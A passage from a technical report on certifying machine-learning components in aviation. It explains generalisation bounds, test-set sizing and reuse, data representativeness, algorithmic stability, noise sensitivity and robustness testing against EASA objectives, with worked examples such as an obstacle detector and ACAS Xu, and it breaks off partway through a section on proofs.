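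Some of the values are not strictly guarantees either. Two of the nine formulas, including the compression bound, leave out constant factors, so a number calculated from them shows only how the bound changes with the network. The PAC-Bayes formulas assume that the loss has a maximum. Ordinary cross-entropy has no maximum, so an applicant using it must cap it and include the cap in the calculation.

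Loose bounds may also be unreliable for choosing between designs. The bounds before training favoured the smallest fully connected network, and McAllester's version grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. But when the consortium compared the fully connected networks on validation data, the third one looked best, with over six times as many parameters as the smallest.

The consortium also designed a smaller convolutional network, with 424,810 parameters, to reduce the bounds. Catoni's PAC-Bayes bound fell to 0.8, from 14.4 for the first network in the table. Accuracy on the test images also fell, from 91% to 89%, so the smaller network made about a fifth more mistakes. Its guarantee was still weak. Added to a training loss of about 0.2, the bound allows a loss of 1 in operation, which corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about 37%, and another class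 could easily get a higher probability.

The results for three aviation systems differed widely. For a network that detects dents in aircraft skins and has about 7 million parameters, the four bounds calculated after training ranged from 15 to 4,642. For a network that transcribes air traffic control speech and has 310 million parameters, they ranged from 7 to 16,425. The third system replaces the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, with networks of about 13,000 parameters each, and its bounds were between 0.008 and 0.1.

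ACAS Xu is the one success, but it is unusual because its tables already contain the right answers at closely spaced points across the whole ODD. Data is plentiful, and the network is trained to reproduce those answers. An applicant whose system uses a camera has no such table. The bound also applies to the wrong quantity for the safety assessment. The network estimates a cost for each manoeuvre, and the system chooses the one with the lowest cost. If two costs differ by 1%, errors of slightly more than half a per cent in opposite directions can change the command, so the average error in the costs can be small even when many commands are wrong. Under LM-09, the applicant must explain any difference between the metric used for the bound and the one used to assess performance on the test data.

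### Bounds from an independent test set

EASA suggests that applicants can obtain bounds from test data until complexity bounds improve. These test-based bounds do not depend on the size of the network, but applicants need a large test set in addition to the training data.

Suppose the developer has frozen the model, and then draws *n* independent test cases on which the error is always between 0 and 1. For a classifier, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If E<sub>test</sub> is the average error on these cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives

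P(|E<sub>test</sub> − E<sub>out</sub>| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>

An average of many independent results is unlikely to be far from its expected value, and the probability of a given deviation shrinks exponentially as the number of cases grows. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a difference of 0.01 at 99% confidence, the developer needs ln 200 / 0.0002, or 26,492, test cases. The model was already fixed when the developer drew the cases, so the number needed does not depend on the number of parameters and is the same for a network with 13,000 parameters as for one with 310 million.

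The applicant bounds the gap as LM-04 defines it by adding the difference between the training error and the test error to the margin for sampling error in the test. If the model gets 0.5% of the training cases and 0.9% of 26,492 test cases wrong, this margin is 1 percentage point and the gap is below 1.4 percentage points with 99% confidence. The confidence level reflects the random choice of test cases, and the bound applies to the model the applicant submits. This is more useful for certification than a statement about all the training sets the developer might have drawn.

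For the FashionMNIST networks, test results give a much tighter estimate of the true error rate than any of the complexity bounds. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.6 percentage points at 99% confidence. A network that classifies 91% of them correctly therefore has a true error rate between about 7.4% and 10.6%, provided that nobody used the test images to choose or adjust it.

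The MLEAP Consortium considered a bound of this kind but decided against it because it requires too much data. In its example, with a tolerance ε of 0.0001 at 99% confidence, the formula requires 265 million cases. The number of cases grows with the square of 1/ε and much more slowly with the confidence, not exponentially as described in the report. With a tolerance of 0.01, the formula requires about 26,500 cases.

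The report also dismisses a similar bound for held-out data on the grounds that the set of possible networks is infinite. But that bound has to cover only the networks the developer compares on the held-out data, which might be a hundred or just one. MLEAP's results are therefore good evidence against relying on complexity bounds for large networks, but not against test-set bounds.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more test cases than necessary when errors are rare, because it has to hold for every possible error rate. It requires 265 million cases to estimate an unknown error rate to within 0.0001, but showing that the rate is below 0.0001 takes only 46,050 cases if the model makes no errors on them. The second figure comes from the same calculation as the 459 encounters. If the safety assessment sets an upper limit on the error rate, the applicant should usually test against that limit.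 Hoeffding's inequality should be kept for cases where the assessor needs an estimate of the error, or where the error is a continuous quantity with a known maximum.

Either way, the applicant can propose the number of cases, the tolerance and the confidence under LM-04 before the test, then record the result under LM-14.

### Using a test set more than once

If a team measures 100 candidate models on the test set and submits the one with the lowest error, its result will look better than it should. Some candidates happen to suit the cases in the test set, and choosing the lowest error favours them. Suppose all 100 have a true error rate of 10%, and their results on 10,000 images vary independently. The lowest measured error rate will typically be about 9.25%.

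A valid bound has to hold for all 100 candidates at once. The probability that at least one result is misleading is at most the sum of the 100 separate probabilities, so each of them may be only δ/100. The formula becomes

*n* ≥ ln(2 × 100/δ) / (2ε²)

and the team needs about 49,500 cases for a tolerance of 0.01 at 99% confidence. This is less than twice as many as for a single model, which is a modest price for a choice of 100. But the team must have trained all the candidates before it sees any results.

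In practice, teams look at the result, change something and test again, so each new model depends on the test data. Suppose an independent body keeps the test set and tells the team only whether each model passes. After 20 answers, the team could have arrived at any of 2<sup>20</sup> models, about a million, and a bound that covers them all requires about 96,000 test cases. If the team can also see which images the model got wrong, the test data can influence the next model in far more ways, and the bound soon stops being useful.

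Training data are the extreme case, because training uses them to choose among all the forms a network can take. A network with 13,000 parameters of 8 bits each can take 2<sup>104,000</sup> forms. By the same formula, a bound of 0.01 that covers every form requires about 360 million examples. A few tens of thousands of unused cases can therefore establish more than millions of training examples can.

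EASA warns that changing the data or the training after the test may invalidate the test set, and that the applicant may then have to create a new one. This leaves room for judgement. Choosing a new learning rate because the model failed in fog compromises the test set, but correcting a spelling mistake in the test report does not. An assessor can check what happened by asking for a log of every evaluation on the test data, including the failures. Applicants who expect to need several attempts should collect several test sets at the start, because a second flight campaign is expensive.

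### Whether the data resemble operation

All these bounds assume that the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs in operation. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of obstacles in clear weather and 10% in fog. If 2% of the test cases are in fog, its expected miss rate on the test set is 0.69%. At an airport where 20% of encounters are in fog, its expected miss rate is 2.4%. A larger test set with the same share of fog would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.69%.

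The applicant can reduce this problem by reporting the error for each condition separately. An assessor can then recalculate the average for a foggier airport, or for the worst mix of conditions that the ODD allows. This works only for conditions that somebody thought to record. One of MLEAP's speech recognition systems was trained only on recordings from French airports, and it was less reliable when the consortium tested it on a wider range of accents.

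The MLEAP Consortium also showed that adding the wrong kind of data can make a model worse. It enlarged the FashionMNIST training set with slightly rotated and shifted copies of the images, and measured the loss on the unchanged test images as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million. The loss fell until there were 100,000 images, of which 40,000 were copies, and later rose again. The consortium attributes the rise to the copies outnumbering the originals, so that the training data no longer resembled the test data. In the VC formula, the bound always shrinks as *n* grows, so an applicant who counted the copies as new examples would have reported a tighter bound even as the test loss rose.

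Under objective DM-07, EASA asks for checks that the data are complete, meaning they cover the ODD, and representative, meaning they are independent samples in the right proportions. A test set with equal numbers of clear, rainy and foggy scenes may be more complete than a random sample, but it is less representative. The applicant can achieve both by weighting the results, as with the extra encounters in fog in the previous section.

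To show that the data are complete, the applicant can divide the ODD into boxes and count the data in each, but the number of boxes soon becomes unmanageable. Objective LM-16 is more practical and requires the evaluation to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Six parameters of ten intervals each form 15 pairs, which give 1,500 combinations to cover instead of a million boxes. Ten parameters give 4,500 combinations instead of ten billion boxes. A test that covers every pair can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a dark vehicle on a wet taxiway at night.

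Engineers can also plot the data along the two or three directions in which they vary most, a method called principal component analysis, and look for clusters and empty areas. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly. An even spread may indicate that the dataset is complete, but operational data are rarely spread evenly, so it can also indicate that the dataset is unrepresentative. The plot may also leave out much of the variation in the data. For FashionMNIST, the first two directions account for only about 46% of it.

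Representativeness is easier to check for simple quantities such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. The applicant compares their distribution in the data with the expected one, using a statistical test such as chi-square or Kolmogorov–Smirnov. A dataset can pass such a test only because it is too small to reveal a difference. If 2% of encounters are in fog, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none, so a sample without fog would not be unusual. The applicant should state how large a difference the test could have detected.

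No such list of quantities can describe everything that may appear in the background of an image. For backgrounds, EASA describes a "distribution discriminator", a function that estimates how likely a data set is to come from the intended distribution. The applicant has to show that the discriminator gives high values for suitable data and low values for unsuitable data. The discriminator needs no labels, so an applicant could record images on ordinary flights before approval, without using the model's output, and compare them with the test set.

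The MLEAP consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and tried a range of such tools on small data sets, then on larger ones and then on the aviation systems. Several tools gave useful information about tables and images, but the experiments on speech data produced little of use. None of the tools could isolate the effect of individual factors, and all needed experts to interpret the results. A more basic difficulty, according to the report, is that measuring representativeness objectively requires knowing the true distribution, which the applicant does not know.

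The test data also have to be independent of the training data. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the applicant to allocate the test set separately, with no data points in common with the other sets. Ideally, the test data should be real, with synthetic data where appropriate. If a model imitates an existing high-fidelity model, however, EASA allows all its test data to come from the high-fidelity model.

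Removing exact duplicates is not enough for video, because a frame in the training set may have a near-identical neighbour in the test set. The applicant should therefore keep all frames from a flight in the same set, or all frames from an airport if the system has to work at airports where nobody collected data.

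## Demonstrating stability

EASA has two stability objectives. LM-11 covers the stability of the learning algorithm when the training data has replaced data points, added noise or wrong labels. LM-12 covers the stability of the trained model under expected fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise.

EASA's concept paper lists some of the stability evidence for its runway-camera example under the wrong objectives. For LM-11, the developer examined how the loss changed during training, to rule out overfitting and large oscillations. A training curve comes from one data set, so it cannot show the effect of training on a slightly different one. The developer also retrained the network on varied data, which is much better evidence for LM-11, but the paper lists this under LM-07 and LM-08. Under LM-12 and LM-13, it describes which parts of an image most influence the network and how the network's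 errors affect the estimated position of the aircraft. Neither analysis measures how image noise affects the network's output.

Studying other models that will never fly is useful even though the applicant tests the submitted model directly. Data sets contain undetected mistakes, and if the training algorithm is unstable, a few of them could have changed the model considerably. The applicant will probably also retrain the model on corrected or extended data, and will want to know how much of the old evidence is likely to hold. Stability can also limit the generalisation gap.

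### What one training example can change

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, defined the strictest common version of the property. A learning algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every training set *S*, every example *i* in it and every possible case *z*,

|ℓ(*A*<sub>*S*</sub>, *z*) − ℓ(*A*<sub>*S*∖*i*</sub>, *z*)| ≤ β

Here *A*<sub>*S*</sub> is the model the algorithm produces from *S*, *A*<sub>*S*∖*i*</sub> is the model it produces without example *i*, and ℓ is the loss. Removing one example changes the loss on any case by at most β, and replacing one changes it by at most 2β.

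If the loss is never above *M* and the training set contains *n* independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

E<sub>out</sub> ≤ E<sub>in</sub> + 2β + (4*n*β + *M*) √( ln(1/δ) / (2*n*) )

As before, E<sub>in</sub> is the average loss on the training data and E<sub>out</sub> is the expected loss in operation. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. The proof relies on the fact that a stable algorithm's model has nearly the same loss on an example whether or not the example was in the training set, so on average the training loss is close to the loss on new data. Changing one training example changes the difference between the two losses by at most 4β + *M*/*n*, so the difference is unlikely to be far from its average.

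β has to shrink about as fast as 1/*n* because the bound contains the product *n*β. Suppose *M* is 1 and δ is 0.01. If β = 1/*n*, the bound adds 0.076 to the training loss with 10,000 examples and 0.0076 with a million. If β = 1/√*n*, it adds about 6.1 in both cases, which makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

This demand comes partly from the method of proof. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) proves a bound in which β is multiplied by roughly ln *n* instead of √*n*, ignoring constants. For an algorithm with β = 1/√*n*, this bound does shrink towards zero as the data grow.

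None of this applies directly to a count of errors, such as the number of obstacles a detector misses. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, β can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm always returns the same function. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use a graded loss, which also penalises correct answers close to the decision threshold. An applicant who wants a bound on misses has to count obstacles in the training data that were only narrowly detected as partial misses.

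### Regularised least squares

Regularised least squares fits a function by minimising the average squared error plus λ times the squared size of the function. For a linear model, the size is the length of the vector of weights, so a larger λ favours smaller weights. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that

β ≤ 2κ²*B*² / (λ*n*)

where the targets lie between 0 and *B*, no input is longer than κ, and no prediction is off by more than *B*. *Algorithmic Stability*, a university text, gives the same dependence on 1/(λ*n*) for regularised linear classifiers.

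Suppose κ and *B* are both 1, so *M* is also 1, and the applicant has 10,000 examples and wants 99% confidence. The last column of the table shows how λ affects the predictions in the simplest case, where every input is 1 and every target is 0.8. The fitted value is then 0.8/(1 + λ).

| λ | Limit on β | Amount the bound adds to the training loss | Prediction when the target is 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
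| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.137 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 12.2 | 0.79 |

Only the first row gives a bound below the largest possible loss, and in that row the model predicts half the right value. With a million examples, λ = 0.1 would add 0.12, still large for a squared error. The formula is also pessimistic. If every input is 1 and λ is 0.1, removing one target changes the loss by at most about 0.00018, one-eleventh of the limit in the table.

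The trade-off in the table applies generally. According to Bousquet and Elisseeff, an algorithm that only minimises the training error cannot be stable in their sense, and a stable algorithm has to make a significant number of training errors. Deep networks often make almost no training errors.

### Stochastic gradient descent and memorised labels

Developers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks an example (or a few) and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on it. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, showed that this procedure is stable if training is short enough. Because the procedure makes random choices, they average the loss over those choices before comparing the two training sets. For a smooth, convex loss (one without separate local minima) and sufficiently small steps, replacing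 one example changes the average loss by at most

(2*L*²/*n*) · Σ<sub>*t*</sub> α<sub>*t*</sub>

where α<sub>*t*</sub> is the size of step *t* and *L* is the steepest slope of the loss.

This follows from comparing two training runs that make the same random choices on data sets differing in one example. Each step has a 1/*n* chance of picking that example, in which case the two sets of parameters move apart by at most 2α<sub>*t*</sub>*L*. At every other step both runs use the same example, and convexity prevents the distance from growing. Adding up the steps bounds the expected distance, and multiplying by *L* turns this into a bound on the expected difference in loss.

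With *L* = 1, steps of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, one pass through the data gives a bound of 0.02 and ten passes give 0.2. A million examples would also give 0.2 after ten passes, because the number of steps grows with the number of examples. To tighten the bound, the developer has to take smaller steps or make fewer passes.

Hardt and colleagues also have a result for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, but the steps must shrink as training goes on, and the number of steps may grow only slightly faster than the number of examples. The proof works because training probably won't reach the changed example until late, when the steps are already small. Theorists are still extending the approach. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026), for example, covers momentum, a popular variant in which each step carries over part of the previous one.

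Because the definition averages over the algorithm's random choices, it does not guarantee that two runs will produce similar models. An algorithm that ignores the data and tosses a coin to choose between two very different models is perfectly stable by this definition.

Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments with random labels came up under generalisation, raise a more serious objection. *Generalisation Literature Review*, a set of reading notes, quotes them as saying that uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so, like the complexity bounds, it cannot be used to distinguish learning from memorising. Suppose a network memorises random labels for images in ten classes. Its training error is close to zero and its true error is 90%, so the algorithm's stability constant must be at least about 0.9. The constant is just as large for correct labels, because the definition covers every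 possible training set.

Uniform stability cannot provide a useful bound for a training procedure that runs long enough to memorise randomly labelled data, which probably includes most procedures used for image networks. It may still provide one for a procedure that stops much earlier. An applicant can check a procedure with a single run by shuffling the labels and training as usual. If the training error still falls close to zero, the bound will not be useful for that procedure.

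Bousquet and Elisseeff also consider weaker properties that average over training sets drawn from the real distribution, so the labels do matter. The resulting bounds are looser. If leaving an example out of training changes the loss on that example by 1/*n* on average, then with 10,000 examples and 99% confidence the bound adds 0.25 to the training loss, compared with 0.076 for uniform stability. Nobody can calculate this average change for a large network in advance. A developer could estimate it by leaving out single examples, but the changes would be so small that measuring them would take a great many training runs. For a neural network, it is therefore more realistic to change a larger share of the data and measure the effect directly.

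### Retraining on changed data

The applicant removes, replaces or mislabels a known share of the training data, retrains the model in the same way and compares it with the submitted one. The comparison should cover individual predictions as well as the overall error. Two detectors that each miss 100 of 10,000 obstacles have the same error rate, but they disagree on 200 obstacles if none is missed by both. Their numbers of misses can never differ by more than the number of obstacles they disagree on. Counting disagreements needs no labels, so the applicant can also do it on ordinary flight recordings.

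For the obstacle detector, a low-level requirement under LM-11 could read:

> A detector retrained by the frozen procedure after a random change to 1% of the training encounters shall disagree with the submitted detector on at most 50 of 10,000 fixed encounters from the ODD, and shall miss at most 20 more of them than the submitted detector does. At least 90% of such retrainings shall meet both limits, with 95% confidence. This requirement applies separately to removing, replacing and mislabelling encounters.

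With no failures allowed, each kind of change takes 29 runs, because 0.9<sup>29</sup> is just below 0.05. The three kinds together take 87. The applicant should add perhaps 29 runs on unchanged data, since random starting values alone will alter some predictions and the assessor needs to know how many. At one day per run, the total of 116 runs would take one machine nearly four months. Requiring 99% of retrainings with 99% confidence would raise the 87 runs to 1,377.

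The 87-run test carries a considerable risk for the applicant, because a training procedure that meets the limits 99% of the time has only a 42% chance of completing it without a failure. Allowing one failure in 46 runs for each kind of change raises the total to 138 runs and the chance of passing to 78%.

How the data is changed matters as much as the number of runs. Removing 1% of the frames from a set of videos does very little, because nearly identical frames remain, so the applicant should remove whole encounters. The share of labels deliberately made wrong should reflect the label errors that the data requirements allow. If the label review could have missed errors in 0.5% of the labels, mislabelling another 0.5% is a reasonable test, but mislabelling 10% is not.

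Random removal can also overlook a single influential example. Each run has a 1% chance of leaving it out, so there is a 75% chance that it stays in the data through all 29 removal runs. The applicant could instead divide the encounters into 100 groups and leave out a different group in each run. This takes 100 runs, but every example is missing from exactly one of them. The method is a form of the jack-knife, which EASA suggests for estimating variance under LM-07. If the detector depends heavily on one recording of a fuel truck in the rain, this test has a good chance of revealing that dependence.

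### Limiting the effect of noise on the output

EASA defines the stability of a trained model *f* by the condition

‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < *r* ⇒ ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < *t*

The applicant has to choose the size *r* of the input change, the tolerance *t* and the way of measuring both. Under LM-02, the applicant sets the stability metrics and their acceptable levels when planning the training, and the size of the input change should be representative of the ODD. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 has a stricter definition, which requires the output to stay the same under specified changes to the input. This suits a system that answers yes or no, but the estimated position of a runway corner will always move a little, so it needs a tolerance.

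The requirement can conveniently be written as a limit *K* on the sensitivity, the change in output per unit change in input. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) also treats sensitivity as a property with its own criterion. If the sensitivity never exceeds *K*, a disturbance of size *r* moves the output by at most *K* × *r*. The smallest *K* that holds for every pair of inputs is the model's Lipschitz constant.

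A limit on *K* is meaningless unless the requirement also states how to measure the input disturbance. EASA's runway network receives colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers. Suppose noise can change each number by up to 6 grey levels, and the network's estimate of a runway corner is allowed to move by up to 3 pixels. If the applicant measures the disturbance by its largest single change, the limit on *K* is 3/6, or 0.5 pixels per grey level. If the applicant uses the Euclidean length of all the changes together, the same disturbance can reach about 5,321, and the limit on *K* falls to 0.00056.

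A limit on *K* also covers disturbances that random noise would practically never produce. Suppose an output is the sum of all 786,432 numbers with equal weights. Raising every number by one grey level changes the output 887 times as much as independent noise with a standard deviation of one grey level typically does, because most of the random changes cancel out. But a change of exposure does move all the numbers together, so the applicant should test it separately from sensor noise.

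### Why a bound and a sample can disagree

Sampling finds sensitivities that certainly occur, so the largest one it finds is never above the true maximum. A mathematical upper bound is never below it. The distance between the two can be enormous even in a very small network. Consider network A, which has one input *x* between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, 10*x*), *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, 9.9*x*), *y* = 10*h*<sub>1</sub> − 10*h*<sub>2</sub>

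Multiplying out gives *y* = 100*x* − 99*x* = *x*, so the true sensitivity is 1. The simplest upper bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. These are √(10² + 9.9²) ≈ 14.07 for the first layer and √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.14 for the second, so the bound is about 199. The two hidden units rise together, so the subtraction cancels nearly all of the change, but the bound is high because it allows for them moving in opposite directions.

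Network B has the same weights, but subtracts a constant in each hidden unit:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, 10*x* − 5), *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, 9.9*x* − 4.9), *y* = 10*h*<sub>1</sub> − 10*h*<sub>2</sub>

The second unit now switches on at about 0.495 and the first at 0.5. Between these points the units do not cancel, and the output falls 99 times as fast as the input rises. Everywhere else the sensitivity is 0 or 1.

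| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True maximum sensitivity | 1 | 99 |
| Product of the layers' factors | 199 | 199 |
| Largest slope at 459 random inputs | 1 | 99, but 1 with a probability of about 10% |

If the limit on *K* is 2, network A should pass and network B should fail. The product of the factors cannot show that A is acceptable. B passes random sampling about one time in ten, because its steep part covers only 0.5% of the inputs. With images, the steep regions could be much rarer, so sampling can support only a statistical requirement.

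Multiplying the layers' bounds together gives a looser overall bound as the network gets deeper. If each of ten layers can triple a change in its input, the overall bound is a factor of 59,049. Developers can restrict the layers during training to keep this product small, though this may make the model less accurate. For a network with two hidden units, an engineer can find the exact answer by checking every combination of units that are on and off, but a network with 300 such units has up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. Practical proof methods therefore usually calculate limits on the output for one small region of inputs at a time.

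No method can prove that noise never changes a classifier's answer anywhere in the ODD. As an aircraft approaches an obstacle, the detector's answer has to change at some point from "no obstacle" to "obstacle", and just before that point even a tiny disturbance can change it. The phrase "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" in LM-12 therefore cannot sensibly mean that every answer must stay the same under noise.

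An applicant can base a workable requirement on the scores behind the answer. If noise can change each score by at most 0.04, the answer cannot change when the best score leads by more than 0.08. The requirement could be that at least 99% of encounters have such a lead by the time a warning is due. Testing 459 independent encounters without an exception would show this with 99% confidence. The 0.04 limit has to be proved around each image tested, and the conclusion is correspondingly weaker if the limit is estimated by sampling. Requiring several consecutive detections before raising or cancelling a warning can deal with flickering in the remaining encounters.

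### Where expected noise ends

EASA's material on LM-12 mentions normal cases, singular points (where a function is not well behaved, for instance because its slope jumps), edge cases and corner cases. Its material on the robustness objective, LM-13, also includes singular points, edge cases and corner cases, with snow and fog as examples. The listed conditions therefore do not determine which objective a test belongs to.

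It is more useful to distinguish the condition from the disturbance. The applicant can use the same image, recorded in fog, to test for both LM-12 and LM-13. For LM-12, the applicant adds ordinary camera noise and checks that the output hardly changes. For LM-13, the fog itself is the difficulty, and the applicant checks that the model still behaves acceptably.

The applicant still has to say how much noise is ordinary. Limiting the change in any single pixel value is awkward because random noise has no natural maximum. If the standard deviation is one grey level, the largest of an image's 786,432 independent errors is typically nearly five grey levels. A limit of six covers about 99.8% of images. It is often better to specify the noise distribution, based on the camera's specification and measurements across its permitted temperatures and ages. Repeated frames of a still scene from a parked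 aircraft show the real noise, including any correlation between neighbouring pixels.

The requirements have to fix the line between normal and adverse noise before testing because stability has the stricter pass rule. Suppose the camera can produce noise of up to four grey levels, but the predicted runway corners start to jump at three. An applicant who can still move the line will be tempted to classify everything above three as adverse, because the model might then be allowed to report that no runway is visible. The model would pass both tests, but pilots would regularly lose their guidance with a camera that works as specified. The assessor should also check that the two test ranges meet. If LM-12 tests go up to four grey levels and LM-13 tests begin at eight, no test covers a slightly worn camera with noise of six grey levels.

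Under IMP-09, the applicant has to verify stability again on the deployed model. Conversion to 8-bit numbers can make small input changes disappear or turn them into a jump from one output value to the next, and rounding errors add a further disturbance. If the applicant uses the same images and noise as for the trained model, they can attribute any new jumps to the conversion.

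## Demonstrating robustness

Under objective LM-13, the applicant verifies that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions. EASA expects three groups of test cases. The first covers difficult conditions within the ODD, such as fog or snow for a camera. The second contains out-of-distribution inputs, which differ markedly from the data used to develop the model. EASA calls the third group "adversarial" and defines it broadly, as cases that do not follow from the requirements but may affect the constituent's expected behaviour.

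Researchers often use "robustness" to refer only to adversarial inputs, and in a narrower sense. *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022), a thesis prepared with Airbus, defines an adversarial example as one that looks normal but fools the algorithm. *MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues), the executive summary of that project's final report, notes that "robustness" in ISO/IEC standards covers regular inputs as well as adverse ones, and so includes what EASA calls stability. An applicant and an assessor can therefore agree that a model must be robust but expect quite different evidence.

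### What must stay stable, and under which changes

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis in the journal *Synthese*, fit these uses into one definition. The target is whatever should stay stable, and the modifier is whatever changes. The domain *D* is the set of changes that count, and the tolerance α is the largest acceptable effect. A target *T* is robust if, for every change *m* in *D*,

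*d*(*T*, *T*<sub>*m*</sub>) ≤ α

where *T*<sub>*m*</sub> is the target after the change and *d* measures the difference. Each meaning of "robust" becomes a requirement once the applicant fills in the four terms. For the obstacle detector, this might give:

| Meaning | Modifier and domain | Target | Tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse conditions within the ODD | Fog, with visibility down to 200 metres | Share of obstacles missed | At most 5% |
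| Inputs outside the ODD | Snow on the taxiway, if the ODD excludes it | Share of encounters in which the system reports in time that it is unavailable | At least 99% |
| Adversarial inputs | Any change of up to 2 grey levels in each pixel value | The detector's answer | No change, for at least 99% of images |

A change of two grey levels never hides an obstacle, so the criterion in the third row can require the model's answer to stay the same. The criterion in the first row cannot require this because thick fog can hide an obstacle completely.

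The tolerances in the first two rows are limits on performance itself, whereas the formula limits only the change in performance. A detector that misses 40% of obstacles in clear air and 41% in fog counts as very robust under the formula. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) adapts the definition so that performance must not fall below a permitted level, which is closer to what a safety assessment needs.

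Freiesleben and Grote also require the changes to be interventions, meaning that someone could make them while leaving other things unchanged. If all the foggy recordings come from one airport and the clear ones from another, comparing the two miss rates measures the difference between the airports as well as the effect of fog. To isolate the effect of fog, the applicant needs the same scenes with and without it.

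### Testing by grade of severity

Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many images because the clinics had taken them in poor light. A condition test is meant to find such a weakness before the model enters service. The applicant divides each condition into levels, sets the largest permitted loss of performance at each level, and measures the model's performance against these limits.

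The grades should be defined by measurable quantities, such as visibility in metres for fog, smear width in pixels for blur, and the number of dead pixel rows or frozen frames for a faulty camera. If they are defined only as "light", "moderate" and "heavy", people can argue after the test about which grade a bad result belongs to.

It is tempting to permit more misses as the fog thickens, since the task becomes harder. But the crew also sees less in fog, so the aircraft depends more on the detector. Suppose the crew overlooks one obstacle in 100 in clear air and one in ten in fog, and that the crew and the detector fail independently. If the chance that both miss an obstacle must stay at one in 10,000, the detector may miss 1% in clear air but only 0.1% in fog. A looser limit in fog is reasonable only if something else makes up for it, as in this example:

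| Visibility | Largest permitted miss rate | What makes up for the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1,500 m | 1% | Nothing needed |
| 600 to 1,500 m | 2% | Lower taxiing speed |
| 200 to 600 m | 5% | The aircraft follows a guide vehicle |
| Under 200 m | No limit, because nobody may rely on the detector | The system reports that it is unavailable |

Passing the first three rows with 99% confidence takes 459, 228 and 90 independent encounters respectively, with no misses. Most encounters within each grade should be near the foggy end. Otherwise a detector could pass the third row on recordings made at 550 metres visibility and still fail at 250.

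Summary scores are of limited use for demonstrating robustness. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score that divides a model's accuracy under a disturbance by its accuracy on clean data. A model that gets 98% right in clear air and 90% in fog scores 0.92. One that gets 80% right in clear air and 78% in fog scores 0.98, although it makes more than twice as many mistakes in fog. Another measure, the mean corruption error, combines a model's errors across many kinds of disturbance and five levels of severity, relative to the errors of an older network, AlexNet. Researchers can use it to rank models, but it is unsuitable as a requirement because good results in mild rain can offset very poor results in dense fog.

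Real fog is rare and hard to schedule, so applicants will want to add artificial fog to clear images. This also provides matched pairs of clear and foggy images, which isolate the effect of fog. The results are evidence only about artificial fog until the applicant shows that the model makes similar errors in real fog. A modest number of encounters in real fog is enough to reveal a large discrepancy.

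Belkacem and colleagues distinguish disturbances at the level of the pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. This distinction is useful for checking a test plan, because pixel disturbances are by far the easiest to generate. A plan might contain a million images with noise and blur but none of a vehicle lying on its side or an aircraft being towed backwards.

### Searching for failures

Condition tests sample the disturbances that the applicant thought of, while a search looks for the most damaging disturbance. The search starts from an image that the model handles correctly and tries to find a permitted change that makes the model's answer wrong.

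The most common way to search for inputs that fool a network uses its gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel would affect the score of the right answer. The program changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers this score, reduces any change that exceeds the permitted limit to that limit, and repeats. It then starts again from other points within the limit, since one attempt can stall before the network's answer changes. A search can also work without gradients, by trying many inputs and concentrating on the most promising. According to Freiesleben and Grote, inputs that fool one model often fool others.

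A successful attack is conclusive, and anyone can check it by running the model on the altered image. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because a longer or better search might have succeeded. As with the malware detector, the requirement therefore has to specify the attack, including the method, the number of steps and restarts, and the permitted change.

Some defences also work only against certain attacks, as Freiesleben and Grote point out. If a developer has trained the model against one search method, a test with the same method will overstate its robustness. The assessor should ask for a test with at least one method that the developer did not use.

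EASA suggests adding the adversarial inputs to the training data and retraining the model. This can help, but the applicant then needs to search for adversarial inputs to the retrained model, using images that were not used in the first search. The retrained model may also perform slightly worse on ordinary images, because retraining reduces its reliance on patterns that are informative but fragile. The applicant should therefore repeat the ordinary performance test too.

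Testing a taxiing aid in this way is useful because a failure caused by an invisible change suggests that the model relies on patterns no engineer would accept as signs of an obstacle. This reason holds even though nobody is likely to alter the aid's images pixel by pixel and the draft ED-324 excludes information security. The search does not show how often natural conditions disturb those patterns. Vidot's thesis bounds the average error over possible disturbances instead of the worst case. This average suits natural disturbances better than attacks, because an attacker would choose the worst disturbance.

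### Proof over a region

A proof covers every permitted change at once, including those that no search tried. The basic difficulty already appears in a tiny network with two inputs:

*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

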